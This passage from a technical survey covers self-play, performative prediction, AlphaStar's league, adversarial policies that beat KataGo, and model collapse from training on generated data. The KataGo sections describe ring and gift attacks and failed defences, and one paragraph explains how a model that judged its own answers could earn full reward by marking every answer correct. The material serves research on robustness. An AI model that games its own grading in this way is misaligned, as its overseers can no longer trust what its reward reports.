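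Fictitious play itself can fail to converge in these games. According to Bell and colleagues, it can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and it does converge in almost all games with two players and two moves. Lloyd Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that with more moves it may never converge. Bell and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors isn't zero-sum, because a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, and the oscillations they found there look like the same kind of failure.

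### Opponents who adapt instead of copying

The translation depends on the opponent being a copy. If the opponent instead sees the policy and plays a best response to it, the environment map is different, and so is the optimal policy. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" would now lose 1 per game, while the policy of ¼, ½ and ¼ would still break even. Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against such an opponent, a policy can be ratifiable only if it is a maximin strategy, one with the best possible worst-case payoff. The optimal policy is a maximin strategy by definition, so the stable and optimal policies no longer differ as they did against a copy.

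In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who best-responds will defect whatever the learner does, so the learner's best commitment is also to defect, which earns 1. Anagnostides and colleagues match performatively optimal models with Stackelberg equilibria, which is right for strategic applicants. But a copy in self-play uses the learner's own policy instead of best-responding as a Stackelberg follower would, so the optimal policy can earn 3.

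An adapting opponent also responds much more abruptly than a copy does. If the learner plays 48% rock, 18% paper and 34% scissors, the opponent's best response is to play rock every time. If the learner shifts to 49%, 18% and 33%, the best response is to play paper every time. Mandal gives opponents who best-respond as a reason to drop the sensitivity conditions of earlier work, since those conditions exclude such jumps.

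### Several distinct learners

Many learners share an environment with rivals who are neither copies of themselves nor followers. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies players who each train their own model on data that depend on everyone's models. In its examples, navigation services affect the same traffic, universities admit applicants who tailor their applications to more than one university, and ride-sharing platforms set prices for customers who compare apps.

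A set of models is a performatively stable equilibrium if each player's model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player would do better by switching models, taking into account how the switch would change the data. Only the Nash condition includes each player's steering term.

Two platforms that compete on price show the difference. Suppose a platform faces a demand of 10 − 2θ + θ′ when it charges θ and its rival charges θ′.

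| Outcome | Price | Demand per platform | Revenue per platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performatively stable equilibrium | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.33 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| Highest total revenue | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Like the single seller in the earlier example, platforms that take their demand as given raise their prices until they have no customers left. If each accounts for the customers it would lose by raising its price, both settle on a price of 3.33. Both would earn more if they both charged 5, but then either could earn even more by undercutting the other.

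The Nash equilibrium is therefore the stable policy in self-play but the counterpart of the optimal model for these platforms. When one player in a symmetric game changes strategy, the copy in the other seat keeps its old strategy, so there is no steering term to include. A platform does have to include one, because its customers react when it changes its price.

Narang and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium when the players' combined influence is weak enough. Farina and Perdomo later removed this condition on the sum of squared ρ values by using mixtures. Nash equilibria are harder to find. The game generally has to be monotone, the multiplayer counterpart of convexity, and strongly convex losses don't ensure this. If the game is strongly monotone, trial and error takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples to reach an error of Δ, where d is the total number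 of parameters in the players' models. If a player knows how its own model shifts the data and the shift is linear, it needs only about d/Δ samples, even without knowing its rivals' effects. A player that doesn't know its own effect can alternate between estimating it and improving its model, with a similar number of samples.

### Too many forecasters

Adding learners can also destabilize a system that would settle with any one of them alone. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) gives the example of hedge funds that all forecast the same price and move it by trading on their forecasts. In the paper's model, the outcome is linear in the features, and each agent's forecast pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, with a strength set by the agent's influence λ_i. Every agent divides a total weight of 1 among the features and adjusts the weights by the same kind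 of exponential update as above.

This model has one stable set of forecasts (provided the features aren't redundant), and those forecasts also have the lowest total loss. The agents reach them if their learning rates are low enough for their combined influence. For any fixed learning rate, though, a large enough combined influence can lead to chaos. Piliouras and Yu use a formal definition of chaos, under which there are uncountably many starting points such that any two of them lead to paths that repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but never stay close.

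A simple version has two uncorrelated features of equal variance and equal predictive value, and every agent has an influence of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Near the stable forecast, each round multiplies the agents' common error by 1 − 0.1(1 + n), where n is the number of agents. With ten agents the factor is −0.1, and the error almost vanishes in one round. With thirty it is −2.1, so every correction overshoots by more than the last, because each agent corrects the whole error as if the others weren't adjusting too. The chaos theorem also covers a single agent with enough influence, so chaos doesn't require competition.

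### Performative Markov games

Mandal's performative Markov games, the most general of these models, combine several learners with an environment that has states. The players' policies together determine the transition probabilities and every player's rewards. If each player independently runs the weighted update from the single-player case, an equal mixture of the joint policies they deployed approaches local stability regardless of how the environment responds. The bound depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, not on the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

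Global stability is harder to reach than with one player, because a rival can create the obstacle that previously required a responsive environment. Mandal shows this with a two-player version of the survival chain in which the rules never change. The second player chooses which of the first player's actions is safe at each stage, and gains when the first player fails. Suppose there are two stages and a wrong action is fatal. The first player picks each action half the time, and the second makes either action 1 or action 2 safe at both stages, with equal probability. This mixture is locally stable, as in the original chain, but the first player would double its chance of survival by always taking action 1.

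Unlike the original chain, this game has a globally stable solution. If the second player chose the safe action afresh at each stage, every policy of the first player would survive a quarter of the time. But the locally stable mixture isn't that solution, and the independent updates are not guaranteed to find it.

Mandal obtains global stability for potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone switches policy. Players who each follow their own gradient are therefore all trying to increase the same function. Mandal's guarantee leaves a gap that grows with the potential's sensitivity to the deployed policies. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) had already shown for several gradient methods that at least one of the deployed policies comes close to a solution, and that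 the latest policy converges in the long run. These results concern policies that the players actually use, not averages over the run.

A game in which the players share every payoff is a potential game, but so is the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches to defection gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so the potential can be set to 0 when both cooperate, 2 when one defects, and 3, its maximum, when both defect.

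## What do trained self-play systems show that the theory predicts or misses?

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps switching to a best response against its latest copy cycles through the three moves. StarCraft II is a much larger strategy game, in which two players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Many of its strategies also beat one another in cycles, so a learner could get stuck in a similar way. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained in 2019 against a league of opponents, partly to avoid such cycles. AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players.

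### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind first trained a neural network for each of the game's three races to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents started from these networks and continued with reinforcement learning, earning 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of each agent and added it to the league as a possible opponent. The agents differed mainly in whom they played:

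- Three main agents, one per race, played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Each started again from the imitation network after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a fixed time.
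- Six league exploiters played against all past players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players. A main agent met a past player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that player and p sets how strongly it favours hard opponents. If the agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, then with p = 1 it plays them in 7%, 36% and 57% of its games against the three. Fictitious play would give each a third. Vinyals and colleagues preferred the uneven weights because exploits are rare, and an agent that trains for a good average result can ignore them.

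They also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. The last column of the table gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Rating | Win rate against hardest past version |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copies only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
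| Half latest copies, half hard past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents that trained only against their latest copies could no longer beat some of their predecessors, as the theory would suggest, but they still became strong. Training against all past players equally gave the lowest rating, although it is closest to fictitious play, the only one of these methods with a proof of convergence in zero-sum games. The proof is about average play in the long run, so it doesn't imply fast progress.

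Adding main exploiters to the last setup raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On this rating scale, a 284-point gap corresponds to winning about 76% of games.

In the full league, cycles were common among exploiters but rare among main agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted sets of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and about 200 included only main agents. Part of this difference arises because far more sets of three include an exploiter, but even if only one player in ten was a main agent, cycles would be about 15 times as frequent in those sets.

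### Games with a ladder and games with a circle

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why self-play makes progress in some games and cycles in others. Let φ(v, w) be how well agent v does against agent w. A game is transitive if each agent has a rating f and

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A game is cyclic if every agent's wins and losses cancel out when averaged over all opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

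The modified rock-paper-scissors from the previous section, where rock beats scissors for 2 points and the other wins are worth 1, splits into a rating for each move and a cyclic part. Each move's rating is its average payoff against the three moves, which is ⅓ for rock, 0 for paper and −⅓ for scissors. Subtracting the rating differences from the payoffs leaves the cyclic part, an ordinary game of rock-paper-scissors in which every win is worth 4/3. Rock has the highest rating, but the unexploitable strategy plays paper twice as often as rock, so a rating can be a poor guide to play when the cyclic part is large.

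An agent that improves against its copy improves against everyone if the game is transitive, but in a cyclic game a gain against one opponent comes with a loss against another, so there may be no best agent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train a population of agents with different strengths. In two games about dividing limited resources, their population methods did much better than self-play.

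### Why a league doesn't fit the basic distribution map

The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. A league violates this assumption because a main agent with the same parameters would face different opponents on day 10 and day 40. By day 40, the league has saved more players and the exploiters have changed.

Some of AlphaStar's training data also came from slightly older policies. The learner used each game in its replay buffer, a store of recent games, twice, and the machines that played the games updated their copy of the network only every ten seconds. AlphaStar partly corrected for this by giving more weight to actions that the current policy was more likely to take, but the weighting didn't change which opponents the older policies had faced.

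The stateful framework of Brown, Hod and Kalemaj can describe such a system if the state includes everything that carries over: the saved players, their estimated win rates, the other agents' parameters and the stored games. An old player's share of the opponents can grow again in AlphaStar's league, because the agent faces that player often once it forgets how to beat it, whereas in fictitious play each old policy's share only shrinks as the pool grows. Several agents also learn at once, as in Mandal's performative Markov games, but the data in those games depend only on the current policies.

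Farina and Perdomo's result for responses that depend on the past would allow for all of this. But it generally doesn't cover neural networks, and its guarantee would apply only to the opponents the learner had met.

A stable mixture is a closer match. Vinyals and colleagues computed a Nash equilibrium of the league, a mixture of saved players that no other saved player can beat on average. This equilibrium gave most of the weight to recent players, which they take as evidence that training didn't cycle or regress. But the mixture is truly stable only if no possible policy can beat it, and the league contains only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. The agents DeepMind entered on the public ladder were also single main agents, not this mixture.

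In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020) point out that fictitious play requires averaging past policies, which is complicated with neural networks. Their method trains several agents at once, each against whichever of the others is hardest for it. They prove that the latest policies approach an equilibrium without averaging, but the proof assumes a convexity condition that neural networks may not satisfy.

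The performatively optimal policy is even harder to identify in such a system. DiGiovanni and Zell note that the strongest form of regret compares a learner's reward with what it could have earned by choosing differently, given how the other players would have reacted. In self-play, those players are copies of the learner whose behaviour depends on the entire history of the game, so one early change could alter everything they do afterwards.

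### How far from stable is a superhuman Go program?

No opponent can beat a stable policy on average in a zero-sum game, so a researcher can test a policy by freezing it and training an opponent to beat it. Vinyals and colleagues note that AlphaStar's ladder games don't measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

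KataGo learns by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to examine possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely, so they trained a second adversary against KataGo with that rule added.

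Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won every game against KataGo without search and 97% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the adversary averages about 0.95 per game at 4,096 visits, whereas it could average at most 0 against a stable policy.

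Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts that it will win with over 99% confidence, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned this strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer assistance.

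Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have some weakness, since perfect play is out of reach in a game with about 10^172 positions. But they also expected self-play to have removed the easy ones. Bell and colleagues' theorem about ratifiable policies was proved for much simpler learners, but it suggests how a serious weakness could remain. A value-based learner has to correct its choices only in states it keeps visiting. If KataGo's copies rarely built large rings against each other, training would have done little to improve how it handled them.

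### Three defences

After the attack became public, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started some of its self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first. By May 2023, KataGo almost always beat the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of the others alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. None of the three defences stopped newly trained adversaries.

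| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
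| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. More search weakened some of the attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, the new ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The newly trained attack on the nine-round program won 4% at 4,096 visits.

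The nine rounds of training didn't cycle. Each new version of KataGo, with a little search, generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries could also beat earlier versions of KataGo. But nine rounds is very few, since fictitious play needed hundreds to get close to equilibrium in the modified rock-paper-scissors, which has only three moves. More rounds in Go would have taken a lot of computing power, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defence.

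The transformer experiment shows that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may discourage exploration. But a lack of ring positions in training can't be the whole explanation, because after KataGo had trained on them, it could handle the rings it had seen but still lost to new ones that people find no harder. In the theory, a best response is the best of all possible policies, but KataGo's training can only adjust a network in small steps, and what the network learns about one ring may not carry over to another.

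*A-PSRO* (2023) describes earlier work that compares the structure of real games to a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents cycles. Wang and colleagues cite the same work for the claim that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, and they regard their adversary as evidence against that claim. The scarcity of cycles among AlphaStar's main agents suggests that the claim may still hold among strong players. The Go cycle connects players of very different strength, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

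### Language models that play against themselves

Researchers also use self-play to train language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) trains one model to both write and solve short programming puzzles. A program runs the code to check that each puzzle is valid and each answer is correct. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, or zero if the model never solves it. A puzzle solved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. The paper reports that the model improved on coding and mathematics tests without training on any human-written problems.

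In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues have a model play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself, and the rules decide who wins. They report that the model improved on mathematics tests, although it had trained only on games. Models trained against a fixed opponent tended to learn to exploit it. Models trained by self-play gradually stopped writing out their reasoning unless the training method kept a separate baseline reward for each player's role.

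*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) trains a single model to both damage and repair its own reasoning. The method starts with a problem the model reliably solves, then prompts the model to rewrite part of a correct solution to contain an error. The model must continue from the damaged text and still reach the known answer. Training alternates between making the errors harder to recover from and making the model better at recovering, and both updates change the same parameters.

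Safety researchers have used self-play to train models to resist harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both attacker and defender, and the attacker must also send harmless requests so that the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against many defenders at once, which produced more varied attacks than training against a single defender would have.

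A copy of the model acts as an opponent in *SPIRAL*, sets the tasks in *Absolute Zero*, and creates the difficulties in the reasoning experiment. In all three, something other than the model decides which answers are right. If a copy also judged the answers, a model that gave every answer full marks would get the highest possible reward. No other model could score higher with that judge, so the model would be both stable and optimal, however bad its answers were.

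### Why does ability rise at all?

The definitions of performative prediction don't measure ability. In zero-sum self-play, every policy earns zero against a copy of itself, so a beginner and a grandmaster have the same performative risk. A stable policy is a possible end point of training, but KataGo became superhuman while still far from one.

Balduzzi and colleagues give part of the explanation. In a purely transitive game, the best response is the agent with the highest rating, whoever the opponent is. A learner that could compute exact best responses would find this agent in a single round. Real learners improve in small steps, so most of their progress happens within what the theory of retraining treats as one round.

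Self-play helps with these small steps because a copy of the agent is always an equal opponent. Under the Elo rating system used in chess and Go, the probability P that one agent beats another depends on the difference in their ratings, and the effect of a small improvement on the win rate is proportional to P(1 − P). This is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only about 0.01 against one the agent beats 99% of the time, so the learning signal is about 25 times weaker. AlphaStar's exploiters used the same formula to choose past players near their own level as opponents.

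Zhong and colleagues call this an "auto-curriculum", and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) interprets AlphaStar's league similarly. *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes an easy-to-hard curriculum and explains the role of tree search in Go programs. Search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to imitate them. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. A distribution map could include the search, because the network affects which games and moves the search produces. But the program improves because those moves are better than the network's own, and the conditions in the convergence theorems concern how much the data change, not whether they get better.

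Playing equally skilled opponents doesn't guarantee progress, either. Go programs have learned starting from random play, but StarCraft was much harder to learn without human games. In AlphaStar's smaller experiments, agents that used no human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the built-in "very easy" computer opponent. Agents that only imitated people, without reinforcement learning, reached 936. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries air units, and random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to use them well.

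Starting self-play from the imitation network gave a rating of 1,020, and adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400. Such a penalty can also add the curvature that stopped retraining from cycling in rock-paper-scissors. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of continuing to explore human strategies.

The league also needs a great deal of computing power. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to reproduce it on a smaller scale, where giving the exploiters as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per training period. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent and fell further behind as training continued.

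## What happens when a generative model is trained on its own output?

Like a self-play program, which generates its own training games, a generative model can end up generating its own training text. People publish what language models write, and developers collect it from the web, along with human writing, to train the next model. Some researchers have warned that models trained this way get steadily worse, a decline they call model collapse. Others argue that developers can easily avoid it.

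### Mixing human text with the model's own

Hardt writes this loop as a distribution map. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability that depends on the text so far. Let P* be the probabilities in human text and P_t those of the model in round t. If a share λ of the new training text comes from the current model and the rest from people, the next token in the training data has the probabilities

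Q_t = (1 − λ)P* + λP_t.

Training minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, retraining therefore gives P_{t+1} = Q_t. Subtracting P* from both sides gives

P_{t+1} − P* = λ(P_t − P*),

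so each round multiplies the error by λ. Suppose that people use a certain word 10% of the time in some context, while the model uses it 2% of the time. With λ = 0.8, retraining raises the model's figure to 3.6%, 4.9% and 5.9%, and to 9.1% after ten rounds. Human text is the stable signal here, and the model approaches it although four fifths of the training text is synthetic.

The synthetic share can also change from round to round. The fraction of the initial error that remains is the product of the synthetic shares so far. It goes to zero exactly when the real fractions add up to infinity or some round uses only real data. For example, if the real fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial size. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the error only falls toward half its initial size.

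For any fixed λ below 1, the only performatively stable model is P*, but it generally isn't performatively optimal. Suppose people choose word A 70% of the time and word B otherwise, and half of the training text is synthetic. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts A about 90% of the time, because favoring A makes the mixed text more predictable. The stable model is therefore better for developers who want a good model of human writing. The studies below mostly measure loss on real data instead of performative risk.

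### Keeping the old data

Hardt also considers a pool that keeps all past data. In each round, developers add r units of human text and g units generated by the current model. Because the model already matches the pool, its own text doesn't change the pool's proportions. The human text does, and it multiplies the error by

1 − r/N,

where N is the new size of the pool. After t rounds N is roughly (r + g)t, so the factor is about 1 − [r/(r + g)]/t. Multiplying these factors together gives an error that falls only as

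t^(−r/(r+g)).

If 10% of each new batch is human text and developers discard everything older, the error halves in about seven rounds. If they keep everything, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as they have already completed, because flawed text from early models stays in the pool. If the initial pool was all human text, the slow rate does no harm, since this idealized model then has no error to correct.

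### How rare words disappear

With λ = 1, the formula gives P_{t+1} = P_t, so every model is stable and doesn't change when trained only on its own output. Any collapse must therefore come from something the idealization leaves out.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of error. Each model trains on a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the true distribution, and its training procedure may not find the best fit. The paper treats the finite sample as the main source. A token with a probability of 1% has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being missing from 100 independent draws. If the token is missing, a model that copies the sample's frequencies gives it a probability of zero, and no later model trained only on generated text can recover it.

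When a model is repeatedly trained only on its own output, one token eventually replaces all the others. Shumailov and colleagues show that a token's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability, so a token that starts at 1% eventually disappears in 99% of runs. Its average frequency over many runs stays at 1%, because it becomes more common in some of the runs where it survives.

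A model trained on its own output can take a long time to lose diversity if each round uses many samples. With M samples per round, the chance that two random tokens from the model differ shrinks on average by a fraction 1/M each round. It halves in 69 rounds if M is 100, but in about 690,000 rounds if M is a million. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) finds that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus, so rare words disappear first.

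Including real data in each round of training lets lost tokens return. If 10 of the 100 samples in each round come from people, a lost token that makes up 1% of human text has about a 10% chance of reappearing in any given round.

### Collapse in a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on a collection of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. For each block of 64 tokens in the original dataset, the model predicted the next 64. They trained the next model on these predictions, which formed a dataset of the same size as the original. They then measured each model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

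Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when no original data was kept. Performance fell only slightly when each round of training also included a random 10% of the original data. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Over the generations, more of the text became highly predictable to the first model, but some was text that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalizing repeated phrases made the problem worse, doubling the perplexity, so repetition wasn't the cause.

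The way the text was generated probably contributed to the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The result for λ = 1 requires such random draws. If generation favours likely tokens, the training data become more predictable than random samples from the model, and diversity can disappear even with unlimited data.

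### What happens if the data accumulate?

In the first of those experiments, each new dataset replaced the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new dataset to the earlier ones. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, but they serve as the real data here.) They trained each new model from scratch, and each model generated a dataset as large as the original. The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

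| Model | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. At 0.3, a model that assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two words writes the first one 79% of the time. A second round of training and generation raises this to 99%. This is consistent with the much faster collapse in the second row when each dataset replaced the last.

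The accumulated dataset is also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a version in which the dataset grew at the same rate but the latest model generated all of it. The fourth GPT-2 model then had a loss of 2.18, much worse than the 1.74 with accumulated data. With accumulation, the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first, so the improvement from 1.82 to 1.74 doesn't show that synthetic stories are as good as original ones. Longer training on the original stories might have helped even more.

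Accumulation also kept the loss roughly constant for a model that generates molecular structures. It worked less well for a model that generates faces, where the error rose slowly and details such as glasses became rare in the generated images.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the benefit with linear regression. Each round fits a line to data generated from an earlier fit plus fresh random noise. The error of the n-th model, relative to the first, depends on what it trains on:

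| Training data in round n | Relative error | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed size | n | 100 |
| Latest output only, growing size | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 5.2 |
| All data so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.6 |

When all data stay in the pool, the data from round i make up 1/i of it when they arrive. Their noise therefore adds 1/i² to the squared error, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Old data limit the effect of new noise, but in Hardt's analysis they also slow the correction of errors already in the pool.

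### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Much of the dispute concerns whether old data disappear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the most alarming predictions assume that developers delete their data after every round, while actual datasets keep growing. Meta trained successive versions of its Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. (Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments.)

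The two sides also use different definitions of "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one experiment with an image generator, training on accumulated data doubled the error by the fifth round, after which the error levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted this as collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

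Even the perplexity results from Shumailov and colleagues do not count as collapse under some of these definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues note that perplexity in those experiments rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as a much larger error than the same amount of natural data would have given, even if that error does not grow without limit. By this definition, Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models trained on accumulated data may have collapsed even though their loss fell. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no comparison with an equally large set of original stories.

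### How much synthetic data can training tolerate?

The answer depends partly on whether the source of the synthetic data improves. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. Hardt's mixture formula suggests how this might happen. If the synthetic text always comes from the same flawed model, the new model keeps a fraction λ of that model's error, however much data it has. With λ = 0.001, the remaining error is a thousandth of the source's error, which could matter for a very accurate model but is too small to call a collapse. If each new model instead replaces the source, the remaining error continues to shrink.

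In Hardt's analysis any positive share of real data is enough, because the model can represent human text perfectly. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give a condition for imperfect models. They prove that retraining returns to the best available model, from any starting point close enough to it, if the ratio of synthetic to real data is below

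α/(2Lw).

Here α is the curvature of the training loss at the best model, L limits how much that curvature changes when an example moves, and w is the distance between the best model's output and the real data. If Lw is a tenth of α, up to five sixths of the data can be synthetic. A less accurate family of models has a larger w, so it needs more real data. An earlier theorem covered synthetic shares only up to one third.

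Text from many models mixes on the web. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies models that influence one another this way without their developers intending it. In Hardt's idealized setting, two models that train on the same pool become identical after one round. Their shared error then shrinks by λ per round, as it does for a single model.

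Developers still use large amounts of synthetic data, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic recipe for training a language model. But training one model on synthetic data is different from repeatedly training models on their own output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, reports that repeated training on purely synthetic data brings diminishing and eventually negative returns in some experiments, and that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes models more fragile. It recommends continuing to include human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough share of real data.

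### Keeping only the outputs that people choose

In the cases discussed so far, the model's output entered the training data unselected. In practice, people often choose which outputs to publish. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and the JourneyDB dataset contains the images that users chose to enlarge.

Ferbach and colleagues assume that a user picks each candidate x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where the reward r(x) measures how much the user likes it. If developers train the next model only on these choices, and users choose from a large number of candidates, then

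p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·e^(r(x)) / E[e^r],

where p_t(x) is the probability that the model in round t produces x, and the average in the denominator is over its outputs. After t rounds, each output's original probability has grown in proportion to e^(t·r(x)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for preferred outputs and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point, gives the same result if the penalty has a weight of 1/t. Developers who retrain on published favourites are therefore optimizing the users' preferences without ever measuring them, and with an ever weaker penalty.

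A model is stable in this loop exactly when all its outputs have the same reward. Retraining converges to the highest-reward outputs that the starting model could produce. All other outputs disappear, even with unlimited data.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward didn't explicitly favour any class, but the class proportions became increasingly unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

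In a version of the second test with two-thirds real data, the proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off. But real data no longer bring the model back to P*. Suppose half of the real images are of type A, and type A's reward is 1 higher than type B's. If half of the training data are filtered this way and half are real, retraining settles at about 67% type A.

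### Filters that make mistakes

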